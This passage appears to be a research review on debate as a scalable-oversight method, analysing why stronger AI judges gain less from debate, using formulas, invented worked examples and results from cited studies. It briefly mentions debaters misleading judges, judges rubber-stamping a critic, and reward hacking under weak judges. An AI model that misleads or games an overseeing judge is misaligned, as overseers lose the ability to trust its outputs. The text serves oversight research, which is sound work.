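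So a debate that corrects wrong answers and spoils right ones at fixed rates can help a weaker judge and harm a stronger one. This harm is real, though it looks like a ceiling effect, and a better measure of accuracy would still show it. Kenton and colleagues don't report either rate, so it's unclear whether Gemini Pro 1.5 lost accuracy because debate corrected unusually few of its mistakes or because debate spoiled unusually many of its right answers.

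The two shares can also differ widely between judges with the same baseline, as they did for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 in Carro and colleagues' experiments. A ceiling can't explain why one of those models gained and the other lost.

Other judges had plenty of room to improve but gained little. Among Rahman and colleagues' judges of COVID-19 claims, debate removed about 3% of the most confident group's mistakes, compared with 47% of the least confident group's. The 47% figure comes from few debates, but a ceiling effect would not produce such a large difference in the share of mistakes removed.

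The image task in Kenton and colleagues' study is a less convincing example. Gemini Pro 1.5 answered 71% of the questions correctly when asked directly, which left 29 points of room for improvement, and debate made no significant difference. But if debate changed the verdict on a quarter of the 128 questions, only a gain of nearly 9 points or more would have been significant. A slightly smaller gain would have removed almost 30% of the mistakes, so a useful benefit could have gone undetected.

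### A line between two plateaus

A judge's performance can also level off for reasons unrelated to the percentage scale. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat it. In the paper's debate game, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are its opponents. The paper gives each model one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater, based on its results.

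A judge with rating *E*<sub>J</sub> that faces debaters with rating *E*<sub>D</sub> has an expected success rate of

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*E*<sub>D</sub> − *E*<sub>J</sub>)/400))

Elo differences express log-odds on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. On this scale, debate's gain over consultancy in Khan and colleagues' experiment is about 172 points for the model judge and 126 for human judges. Elo ratings have no upper limit, so the compression of percentages near 100% can't fully explain a plateau in them.

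Engels and colleagues propose that a player's skill at any such game, *E*, depends on its general ability, *g*, as follows:

*E*(*g*) = *E*₁ when *g* ≤ *g*₁

*E*(*g*) = *E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁) when *g*₁ < *g* < *g*₂

*E*(*g*) = *E*₂ when *g* ≥ *g*₂

Here α = (*E*₂ − *E*₁) ÷ (*g*₂ − *g*₁) is the slope of the line between the plateaus. Below *g*₁ the player is too weak to play the game properly, so a little more ability makes no difference. Above *g*₂ the task is saturated, so extra ability doesn't help. Most people reach that point in tic-tac-toe, where two good players always draw.

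The researchers tested the idea by having models write programs to play a counting game, in which players take turns adding between one and four to a running total and whoever reaches 21 wins. The programs' ratings were flat for the weakest models, rose with general ability, and levelled off once models found the best strategy. In other games a plateau may lie outside the range of models tested, so the researchers chose between a line with no plateau, a line with one and a line with two, using a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters.

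The debate experiments used 13 models, from Llama 3.2 3B to a 2025 version of GPT-4o. The measure of general ability was each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. The debates had three rounds and covered 20 questions from each of four datasets. On TruthfulQA, QuALITY and PrOntoQA, models with higher general ability were better judges but no better as debaters. On BoolQ, judging and debating performance both changed little with general ability.

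They also estimate, much less encouragingly, that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time if the strongest debater were 400 points above the judge in general ability, even with the best number of intermediate models to help. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time. But the models they tested spanned only 274 points, so this figure assumes that both fitted lines continue beyond the data without leveling off.

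The larger limitation is that Engels and colleagues measured how often judges succeeded after a debate, not how often they would have succeeded alone. On TruthfulQA and PrOntoQA, a stronger judge would probably also answer more questions correctly without help. The judge rating could therefore rise whether the gain from debate grows, stays the same or shrinks.

Their model would be more informative with a separate curve for direct answering. The figures below are invented. Direct answering begins to improve at a general ability of 100, gains one Elo point per further point of ability, and levels off at a rating of 300. Debate begins to help only at an ability of 150, then gains two Elo points per further point of ability, but levels off at a rating of 250. The accuracies assume an opposition rating of zero.

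| General ability of judge | Direct answering | Debate | Gain of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 57% | 50% | −7 points |
| 275 | 73% | 81% | 8 points |
| 400 | 85% | 81% | −4 points |

Two curves that never fall can thus produce a loss, then a gain, then another loss. In this example, the weakest judge can answer some questions but can't yet follow a debate, while the strongest keeps getting better at answering alone after its accuracy with debate has stopped improving. Kenton and colleagues found the same pattern on shared-information tasks, but their four judges are too few to fit two such curves, so this is only one possible account.

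### Harder questions for the same judges

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate a judge's room for improvement from its need for help. The study used a judge's verdicts as the training signal for a model. With a deliberately weakened judge, adding an opponent's turn helped, and adding a rebuttal helped further. With the standard judge, preliminary experiments found no benefit from the rebuttal. The paper attributes the difference to the weaker judge having more room for improvement. But the researchers had also predicted that a judge unable to solve the problems would rely more on the debate, which would produce the same result.

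Testing stronger judges on harder questions would separate these explanations more cleanly. Suppose a weaker judge scores 60% alone on a set of questions and a stronger one scores 85%. Researchers could find a harder set on which the stronger judge also scores about 60% alone, then run debates on both sets with the same debaters and rules. If the stronger judge gains about as much from debate on the harder set as the weaker one does on the easier set, its gain on the easier set was small because it had little room to improve. If it still gains less, or loses accuracy, a ceiling isn't the reason.

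The harder questions must not be too hard for the debaters, as the science questions in GPQA seemed to be when Khan and colleagues tried them. Kenton and colleagues' two versions of GPQA partly solve this problem, since the debaters see an expert's explanation in only one of them. If a judge gains from debate only in that version, the debaters' lack of knowledge explains why it doesn't gain in the other, rather than a lack of room to improve.

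Researchers also shouldn't choose the harder questions by picking those the judge has just answered wrongly. The judge's baseline on them would be zero, so any change of answer would count as a gain, even if the judge had only guessed again. Researchers could instead use difficulty ratings from other models or people. If debate changes about a quarter of verdicts, the test would also need about 400 questions in each set to detect a 10-point difference between their gains.

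## Are capable judges answering from their own knowledge?

Capable judges probably do answer partly from their own knowledge, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. Debate can help a judge only on questions it can't already answer. A more knowledgeable judge has fewer of those, so it would gain less even if the debates were just as informative.

### A judge that knows some answers and guesses the rest

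Suppose a judge knows the answers to a share *k* of a set of two-option questions and guesses the rest. Working alone, it gets all the known questions right and half of the others:

accuracy under direct answering = *k* + ½(1 − *k*) = ½(1 + *k*)

After reading a debate, the judge answers a share *d* of the unknown questions correctly. On the questions it knows, the debate talks it out of the right answer with probability *h*:

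accuracy under debate = *k*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *k*)*d*

Subtracting the first from the second gives

gain of debate = (1 − *k*)(*d* − ½) − *kh*

The first term is the gain from debate on the unknown questions, and the second is the loss from debate on the known ones. The table uses invented values, with *d* = 0.75 and *h* = 0.1.

| Share of answers known (*k*) | Direct answering | Debate | Gain of debate |
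|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 78% | 18 points |
| 70% | 85% | 85.5% | 0.5 points |
| 90% | 95% | 88.5% | −6.5 points |

The gain reaches zero when *k* is about 0.71, where the judge is right about 86% of the time on its own. But debate raises accuracy on the unknown questions from 50% to 75% in every row, so the debates are equally informative and only the number of questions that need them changes.

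If *h* is zero, debate removes the same share of every judge's mistakes, 2*d* − 1, which is half in this example. A pure ceiling effect gives the same result, so scores alone can't separate the two explanations. They differ in how the judge reaches its verdict, because a judge that relies on its own knowledge would give the same answer whatever the debaters wrote.

The most important assumption is that *d* doesn't depend on *k*. A judge that knows more may also be better at weighing arguments. If *d* rose to 0.9 for the judge that knows 70% of the answers, its gain would be 5 points instead of 0.5. But the questions that a knowledgeable judge can't answer may be unusually hard to argue about clearly. If *d* fell to 0.6, the same judge would lose 4 points.

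### Comparing verdicts with first answers

The before-and-after answers that Carro and colleagues collected partly test these assumptions. Based on their counts, Gemini 3 Flash kept its first answer in 97% of judgements, GPT-5.2 in 92% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 88%. Human judges, whose first answers were right only about half the time, kept theirs in 74%.

The models' consistency doesn't show whether they ignored the debates, because a judge that read a debate carefully and reached the right verdict would also keep its first answer whenever that answer was right. Wrong first answers are more informative, because a good debate would favor a different answer. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash corrected a larger share of their wrong answers than people did (43% against 35%), so these two judges were no more likely than people to keep a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected only 18%, though all three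 models had few mistakes to correct.

The same figures show that the formula is too simple in treating every wrong first answer as an unlucky guess. Debate should correct such guesses with probability *d*, or more than half the time, but none of these judges corrected more than half of their wrong answers. Among Rahman and colleagues' judges of COVID-19 claims, only the least confident group did, correcting 62%. Judges evidently hold some false beliefs, or are reluctant to take back their first answer.

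Suppose the judge has a false belief about a share *w* of the questions, and debate corrects it with probability *c*. The gain becomes

gain of debate = (1 − *k* − *w*)(*d* − ½) + *wc* − *kh*

If the judge never guesses, this reduces to the earlier formula for a debate that corrects some wrong answers and spoils some right ones.

*h* also varies widely. GPT-5.2 gave up about 1% of its correct first answers and Claude Sonnet 4 about 10%. If *h* were 0.01 in the original formula, the gain wouldn't reach zero until the judge knew 96% of the answers.

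### Memorised test questions

A judge may have a high *k* because its training data contained the question or the text it was based on, rather than because the judge is more capable. Newer models are usually more capable, but developers also usually train them on more recent text, which is more likely to include a published test. If memorization raises these models' scores under direct answering, debate has less to add, and its smaller advantage appears to result from their greater capability.

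Khan and colleagues used direct answering partly to check whether judges were relying on their own knowledge. Their stories came from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, so GPT-4-Turbo could easily have seen them in training. Without the story it scored 48%, about what guessing would give. Rearranging the formula gives *k* = 2 × direct accuracy − 1, so *k* was about zero.

The same calculation gives a *k* of 0.2 for their human judges, who scored 60%. So *k* must include anything that helps a judge answer without the debate, such as clues in the wording of the answers.

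A score near 50% under direct answering doesn't completely rule out memory. A judge that can't recall a story from the question may recognise it when the debaters quote from it, and remember how it ends. Its score would then rise under debate but not under direct answering, making debate look more useful than it is. Researchers could check for this by giving the judge a quoted passage and asking what happens next.

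When *k* is zero, the gain over direct answering is *d* − ½, so it should grow if better judges make better use of a debate. This fits Khan and colleagues' results on stories, where stronger model judges were clearly more accurate under debate.

When the judge sees everything the debaters see, a high score under direct answering may come from memory or from reasoning, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Gemini Pro 1.5 probably scored 84% on the shared-information tasks of Kenton and colleagues, which corresponds to a *k* of 0.68. Those questions came from public collections, so the model may have seen some of the answers before. Newly written questions would avoid the problem.

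### A judge that can't see the picture

Researchers can also limit what the judge knows by asking about something it can't perceive. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) used questions about images and a judge that could read only text. The debaters were four models with about 7 billion parameters each, all of which could see the images. Two of them debated a question only if they disagreed about it, and each defended the answer it had chosen. The study also used a form of open consultancy, in which one model defended its own answer while the judge questioned it.

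The table gives average results on the questions each model disputed with the others.

| Model | Its own accuracy | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate | Debate's lead over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% | 12.8 points |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% | 7.0 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% | 3.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% | 0.6 points |

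On average, the models answered 42% of these questions correctly. A judge that picked a debater at random would score about the same. The actual judge scored 59% after debates, although it had never seen the images.

The judge also responded to what the models wrote. In consultancy, three of the four models convinced it much more often than they were right. In debate, a model's win rate was close to its accuracy.

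However, the judge could still draw on other knowledge. It was a reasoning model, trained to work through problems at length before answering, and its 32 billion parameters made it much larger than the debaters. Each debater gave it a written description of the image, and its instructions included checking each claim against common sense. On a question about a college subject, it might take the facts from the descriptions and work out the answer itself. The main results don't include the judge's score when given only the question, or only the question and descriptions, so we can't calculate *k* or isolate the effect of the arguments.

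Debate's lead over consultancy can shrink even when the judge doesn't become more knowledgeable. The judge is the same in every row of the table, but the lead falls from 13 points to less than 1. More accurate models were better consultants because each argued for its own answer, so consultancy caught up with debate.

Kenton and colleagues used questions from one of the same collections, MMMU, with a judge that could see the images. Debate made no significant difference. The contrast fits the idea that debate helps most when the judge can't find the answer itself, but it is only suggestive because the two studies used different baselines and very different models.

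### Solving the problem instead of checking the argument

A judge that doesn't know the answer in advance can solve the problem while reading, then side with whichever debater agrees with it. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, studied whether reasoning models work this way when they grade mathematics. The researchers took correct solutions and spoiled the reasoning but kept the right final answer. They removed a step, put the steps in the wrong order, deleted a necessary fact from the question, or had a model write a circular argument. A grader that only works out the answer and checks that it matches will tend to miss these flaws.

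All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. But when they graded 1,001 altered solutions with faulty reasoning and correct final answers, OpenAI's o1 marked down only 25%, GPT-5 52%, and Claude Fable 5, the best grader, 83%. When the final answer was also wrong, every model marked down at least 97%.

The researchers gave an easier set of problems to 195 people, who solved 81% of them and noticed 75% of the flaws in solutions that reached the right answer. The people were therefore almost as good at checking an argument as at producing one. They also spent less time grading than solving, while the models wrote more when grading a flawed solution than when solving a problem.

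In one example, someone watches a 52-hour show over five days, and the grader has to check a solution that calculates how many hours remain for Friday. The steps are out of order, so the solution uses Thursday's total before calculating it. GPT-5.4 noted that the final answer, 19 hours, was right, recalculated each figure, and gave full marks, though it called the order "not ideal".

To test whether the final answer was causing these verdicts, Sun and colleagues took spoiled solutions that four open models had accepted and raised the final answer by one, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models reversed between 51% and 87% of their verdicts. The results were similar when they kept the original text and replaced only the model's internal activity at the final answer with its activity from the altered version.

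For debate, this suggests that a judge able to solve the problem may choose the right answer without properly assessing either argument. If it can't solve the problem, it has to tell a good argument from a bad one, and it may be worse at this than its problem-solving ability suggests. In the formula, *k* would then rise from one generation of models to the next while *d* lagged behind.

But the graders in this study had no opponent to point out the flaws, and they could solve nearly all the problems. The results don't show how they would judge arguments about problems they can't solve. The results also don't show that models usually solve the problem first. The researchers read 100 samples of the graders' reasoning and classed 38 as independent solving and 62 as following the solution step by step. They used another model to classify the rest, and it agreed with them on only 73% of the samples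 they had read. More recent models were also better at spotting the flaws, so the failure to spot them doesn't simply grow with ability.

Kenton and colleagues suspected that judges who reasoned first went on to disregard the debaters' reasoning. Elasky and colleagues told some of their judges to start by working on the problem themselves. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, the judge had to derive the expected answer, or at least eight facts about it, before using anything from the debate as evidence.

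In one transcript, the proposer and the critic agreed that a proposed grid was correct, but the judge rejected it after noticing that the input pattern appeared twice in the grid and only once in each worked example.

Despite these instructions, both judges on the puzzles scored higher with debate than with open consultancy, by 14 and 16 points of macro-F1. On their own, they could solve only 12.5% and 28.8% of the puzzles, so they often had no answer of their own to give.

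This fits the explanation, but the results on programming problems don't. A judge that could solve 65% of those problems alone gained at least 7 points, while two judges that solved 52% and 59% made no significant gain. If the judge's own knowledge were all that mattered, those two should have gained more.

### Changing what the debaters wrote

A more direct test would be to change the transcript and check whether the verdict changes. A judge that relied only on its own knowledge would give the same verdict if the transcript were blank, had its sentences shuffled, or came from a debate about something else. No published experiment seems to have done this with judges of different ability. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues swapped the two debaters' positions, but only to cancel out judges' preference for a particular position.

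Elasky and colleagues came closest to testing this by removing the rebuttals from debates. In the three pairings of models where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time, so they made little difference. But the judges were not ignoring the debate, because the shortened debates still contained the critic's first assessment, which accounted for the whole gain.

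The experiments with planted beliefs also can't show how much a judge would normally rely on general knowledge, because Carro and colleagues told their panels of model judges not to rely on it.

An earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), measured how often a judge gave the same verdict when different models argued the same question. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged all 145 questions, which were moral dilemmas and matters of opinion with no agreed right answer. It favoured the same side in 78% of consultancies, 84% of debates with simultaneous turns and 86% of debates in which one side spoke first. The researchers infer that the judge's prior beliefs strongly influenced its verdicts.

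That is possible, but they didn't measure those beliefs. One side of a dilemma may be easier to defend, in which case a judge with no opinion would favour it too. Some agreement would also occur by chance. If the figures are the share of verdicts for the more popular side, judges choosing at random would average about 64% in the consultancies, which had eight verdicts per question, and 58% in the simultaneous debates, which had 24.

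To test the explanation properly, researchers could first ask each judge every question many times without a debate. A question would count as known if the judge always answered it correctly, and as unknown if its answers were split. The judge would then read either a debate about that question or a debate about a different one. On the unknown questions, the difference in accuracy between these two conditions would estimate *d* − ½, and comparing the estimates across judges would show whether *d* changes with *k*.

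With the values in the first table, replacing the real debate with an irrelevant one would lower the judge's accuracy by 20 points at a *k* of 0.2 but by 2.5 points at a *k* of 0.9. This assumes that the irrelevant debate would lead the judge to abandon as many known answers as the real one. If capable judges lost as much accuracy from this replacement as weaker ones, their own knowledge could not be the main reason they gain less from debate.

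## Does debate stop helping when the debaters know no more than the judge?

The best evidence so far suggests that debate mostly stops helping when the debaters know no more than the judge. In a 2026 study of coding problems and visual puzzles, debate helped judges when the critic was clearly better than they were at telling right answers from wrong ones, and made no detectable difference otherwise. When the researchers upgraded one judge but kept the same debaters, most of the benefit from debate disappeared. However, the study covers only five pairings of models, and a critic that knows no more than the judge can still notice something the judge has missed.

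According to this third explanation, a debate can only give a judge what the debaters have and the judge lacks. On a hidden-text task, only the debaters can see the text, and they keep this advantage no matter how capable the judge becomes. When everyone sees the same information, the debaters' only advantage is their greater ability, so a more capable judge has less to learn from the same debaters, however much room it has to improve.

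Carro and colleagues favour a version of this explanation, suggesting that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Young (2026) proves that if both debaters learned from identical training data, a method that uses only one model can do as well as debate. But Young compares the debaters with each other, not with the judge, so a judge weaker than both might still learn from a debate between two copies of the same model.

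### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues tested that arrangement in proposer-critic debates, where the proposer and critic are copies of one strong model and the judge is a weaker model from the same developer. The critic first assesses the proposer's solution and gives its reasons. The two then exchange two rounds of speeches, writing at the same time in each round. Because the critic is free to agree with the proposer, both debaters can win or both can lose.

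The baseline is open consultancy. The researchers also ran both protocols without the speeches: in one shortened version the judge saw only the problem and the solution, and in the other it also saw the critic's first assessment. Almost every comparison used the same solutions across protocols, so differences in the judge's score come mainly from what else the judge read.

The coding and puzzle tasks are both shared-information tasks. The coding task used 976 competitive-programming problems from the CodeContests+ collection, and a program counted as correct if it passed a set of hidden tests. The puzzle task used the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Only an exact match counts as correct.

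### Scoring a judge that tends to say yes

If 61 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that accepts all of them is 61% accurate without having assessed anything.

Macro-F1 penalises this. Let *a* be the number of right solutions the judge accepts, *b* the number of wrong solutions it rejects, and *m* the number of mistakes it makes of either kind. Then

F1 for right solutions = 2*a* ÷ (2*a* + *m*)

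F1 for wrong solutions = 2*b* ÷ (2*b* + *m*)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. The judge that accepts everything has *a* = 61, *b* = 0 and *m* = 39, which gives 0.76 for right solutions, zero for wrong ones, and a macro-F1 of 0.38. Another judge might accept 50 of the right solutions and reject 11 of the wrong ones. It is also 61% accurate, but its macro-F1 is 0.54.

The distinction matters because Elasky and colleagues want to use the verdicts as training rewards. Accepting a wrong solution rewards the model for flawed work, which does more harm than withholding a reward from a correct one.

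### What separated the five pairings

In the table, one point is 0.01 of macro-F1. The critic-judge gap is the critic's macro-F1 minus the judge's when the judge sees only the problem and the solution. The values here are calculated from the study's published counts of each critic's right and wrong assessments.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain over open consultancy | Critic-judge gap |
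|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler judge prompt) | +19 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 | +18 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 | +12 |
| Coding | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) | −6 |
| Coding | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) | +1 |

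Neither the judge's own solve rate nor the difference in solve rate between debater and judge predicts how much debate helps. Qwen3.5-122B solved 8.5 percentage points more of the coding problems than its judge, and gpt-oss-120B solved 8.7 points more than its own, but debate helped only Qwen3.5-122B's judge.

Every debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, with solve rates of 60% to 74% and checking accuracies of 76% to 91%. Because this held in all five pairings, it can't explain why two of them gained nothing from debate.

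The critic-judge gap does separate the two groups. It was 12 to 19 points where debate helped and close to zero or negative where it didn't. gpt-oss-20B shows why solve rates mislead. It solved fewer coding problems than Qwen3.5-35B but scored much higher at assessing a finished program without help (0.79 against 0.66, on programs by different proposers). Its critic scored only about 0.73, so the critic had no better assessment to offer than the judge's own.

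The gap is a weaker predictor of the order of gains within the successful group. Claude Opus 4.5 had the smallest of the three positive gaps but the largest gain. With only 120 puzzles, the margin of error on that gain is about 10 points either way, so the order may be due to chance.

Where debate helped, it mainly led judges to reject more wrong solutions. As the judge, Qwen3.5-35B rejected about 39% of wrong programs after consultancy and about 67% after debate. It accepted about 95% of correct programs under both protocols.

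When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the problem and the solution on the puzzles, it wrongly rejected a solution in 21.0% of cases and wrongly accepted one in 16.0%. Hearing the proposer explain the rule reduced wrongful rejections to 2.5% but raised wrongful acceptances to 27.7%. Adding the critic's objections reduced wrongful acceptances to 18.5% and wrongful rejections to 0.8%.

### Does the judge check the criticism?

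A critic's advantage doesn't help a judge that ignores the substance of the criticism, so Elasky and colleagues propose a second condition, that the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them as testimony. They had Claude Opus review the judges' verdicts and record whether the judge had done some work of its own, such as tracing the program or testing a rule on another example. The table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done such work.

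| Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's first assessment | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The last two judges often checked solutions when there was no critic, but checked them much less often when there was one. The margin of error on each rate is 10 to 13 points, so Qwen3-4B's fall from 67% to 53% could be due to chance, but its fall from 61% to 25% is too large to be.

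One coding problem asks for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposed program ruled out only values of *s* below *n*. Without a critic, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, retraced the sample inputs from the problem statement, found no fault and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge could test that claim without solving the problem itself. It worked through its own example with *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, found that the smallest possible total was 5, and rejected the program.

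In one failed case, gpt-oss-120B wrote a program that worked for every input except zero, where it printed 4 instead of 1. The critic identified zero as the failing input but got the printed value wrong. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks that wrongly included a special rule for zero in the program, and it accepted the program with 99% confidence.

These examples fit the second condition well, but the rates may overstate how well the better judges did. Nobody has compared the reviewer's ratings with a person's. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post about the study, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suspect that their judges were "likely just rubber stamping" the critic, even though the prompts told the judges to verify everything.

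The error rates partly support that suspicion. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges made mistakes in 12%, 8% and 19% of debates, and their critics in 11%, 9% and 22%. The judges were about as accurate as their critics, but a judge that combined its own checking with the critic's should have made clearly fewer mistakes than the critic alone.

The judges sometimes overruled the critic, though. The forum post gives their recall, the share of solutions of a given kind that a judge labels correctly, according to whether the critic was right. Qwen3.5-35B's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong, whereas a judge that always copied the critic would have scored 1 and 0. Qwen seems to have lost about as much as it gained by overruling the critic. Some of the drop in recall is probably because the solutions a critic gets wrong are harder for anyone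 to assess.

The third explanation's prediction depends on whether judges check the critic's objections or just copy its answers. Suppose a judge alone catches 60 of 100 wrong solutions, the critic also catches 60, and their mistakes are independent. The critic would then catch 24 of the 40 that the judge missed. A judge that checks each objection and keeps its own findings would catch 84, while one that copies the critic would still catch 60. So a critic must be better than the judge to help a judge that copies it, but it only needs to make different mistakes to help a judge that can check its objections.

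### One critique was enough

The macro-F1 scores below show how little the rebuttals added for the judges that benefited from debate.

| Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's first assessment | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

For the large Qwen pairing, the two rounds of speeches raised the cost of the whole set of problems from $21 to $58. Rebuttals changed Qwen3-4B's verdicts more easily, turning 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, but these changes didn't raise its score on the coding task.

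The critic contributed more than extra computation. Elasky and colleagues tried adding a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own solution without seeing the first consultant's. This made no significant difference to Qwen3.5-35B's score and lowered Qwen3-4B's by almost 6 points. Double consultancy helped much more in Arnesen and colleagues' experiments, where the two consultants defended opposing answers. In Elasky and colleagues' test, both consultants could defend the same wrong answer, and neither looked for flaws in the other's work.

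A single critique can therefore replace debate and use less compute when the aim is one verdict on one solution. Rebuttals may still be useful in training, where *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found some benefit from them with a weak judge.

Weak judges did much worse with arguments in an earlier set of experiments. In a February 2026 forum post, Elasky and Nakasako reported on GPT-5-nano judging GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-4B judging Qwen3-8B. Debate scored lower than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, about the same in four and higher in one. In nearly every condition, judges did as well or better when they saw only the proposed solutions, without any speeches.

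The worst results came from coding debates in which two models each proposed a solution and both were wrong. The judge, GPT-5-nano, was right in 11% of these debates, compared with 62% when the same kinds of solutions came with one-sided arguments. Elasky and Nakasako thought the judge assumed one debater must be right because both sounded confident and answered each other's objections.

Faulty coding tests may partly explain debate's poor result. The team later reviewed all 1,140 problems in the original collection and found at least one fault in 57% of them, such as an ambiguous specification or a test that no correct program could pass. A critic can truthfully predict that a correct program will fail a broken test, which makes debate look worse than it is.

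On ARC-AGI, an older and easier version of the puzzles, debate with one proposer scored 72.6% and consultancy scored 78.0%. When the GPT-5-mini debaters chose the best of four drafts for each speech, debate scored 80.1% and consultancy 75.0%. Better arguments can apparently help even a fairly weak judge, although the best-of-four test was the only comparison in which debate scored higher.

### Did the judges only become less agreeable?

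In the replies to the later post, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments questioned the use of macro-F1. The measure favours judges who divide their verdicts more evenly, so debate might score higher just because judges say "correct" less often after hearing a critic. When half the solutions are right, a judge that says "correct" at random half the time gets a macro-F1 of 0.50, and one that says it at random nine times in ten gets about 0.40.

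Elasky and colleagues replied with a calculation for the large Qwen pairing on the coding task. The judge said "correct" in 79.0% of debates and 86.4% of consultancies. A judge who said "correct" at random at those rates would have scored 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy, a difference of about one point. The observed difference was 14 points.

They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, the share of right solutions the judge accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts. J is zero for any judge that guesses, however many solutions it accepts. Debate still beat consultancy significantly in every pairing where it had done so on macro-F1. The same was true of plain accuracy, with smaller gains of 7.6 points for the large Qwen pairing on code and about 11 for each puzzle pairing.

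The judges became better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Wrongful acceptances fell by 7 to 10 points as a share of all verdicts, and wrongful rejections stayed level or fell slightly. If the judges had only become stricter, they would have rejected more right solutions too. Youden's J can't fully rule out that explanation, because a judge that can tell right from wrong to some extent might also raise its J by becoming stricter.

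The choice of baseline is a more serious problem in the olympiad mathematics results that the team added to the post in June 2026.

| Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Debate beat consultancy by 6 points for gpt-oss-20B, which had gained nothing from debate on the coding task. But this judge did just as well with the solution alone, because consultancy had made it agree too often and the critic only corrected this. Qwen3-4B did better with the solution alone than with either protocol. Only Qwen3.5-35B did better with debate than with the solution alone, by 5 points. Its gain over consultancy was about 15 points, which overstates how much debate helped.

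Mathematics is also an awkward test because a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. In one pilot example from Elasky and colleagues, the proposer got the right number but never justified the step that the rest of its argument depended on. A critic that attacked such a step would be making a fair objection, even though the answer was marked as correct.

### Is this still debate?

The same commenter said that a protocol in which the critic may agree with the proposer is a "scaffolded grader" (one model marking work with help from another) rather than adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accept that their debates aren't adversarial. They want to train models both on this version and on one in which one side's win is the other's loss.

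The difference limits what we can conclude from the results about ordinary debate. The judge in a proposer-critic debate, unlike the judge in an assigned debate, can tell which answer the stronger model believes. If the judges relied on the critic's verdict, much of the gain depended on having an honest second opinion, and that part would disappear if the critic were trying to mislead them.

Cooperation may work better than debate with current models. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, judges reached 62.1% accuracy when models worked together to find the point they disagreed on, compared with 49.2% in standard debate. A model that is useful as a critic may therefore not be useful as an opponent in a debate.

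Another commenter pointed out that the critic and judge always came from the same family of models. This could make them unusually good at interpreting each other's output, but it could also lead them to miss the same errors. Elasky and colleagues thought missing the same errors was the more likely problem and planned to test critics from other families. If they are right, their results underestimate how much a critic with different weaknesses could help, even if it is no more capable than the judge.

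The explanation rests on five pairings, and the researchers call it a hypothesis that fits their data, not an established law. They noticed the critic-judge gap in the same results that it explains, and they have not yet used it to predict the outcome for a new pairing. The two pairings without a gain also failed both conditions, so they don't show which condition matters. Testing this would require a judge that only summarises but has a much better critic, and a judge that checks carefully but has a critic no better than itself.

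The study could also have missed small benefits. It had a good chance of detecting a gain only if the gain was above about 3 points for gpt-oss-20B and 5 points for Qwen3-4B.

Code and puzzles suit this method because a critic can point to a failing input or a mismatched square that the judge can check. Objections are harder to check in code than in puzzles, and critics objected to right solutions in 3% to 11% of the coding debates, compared with at most 1.7% of the puzzle debates. The researchers think a false account of what a program does is easier to make plausible because the judge doesn't run the program. With a research proposal or an essay, the judge might have no decisive way to test any objection, so even a critic much better than the judge could fail to help it.

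### A stronger judge with the same debaters

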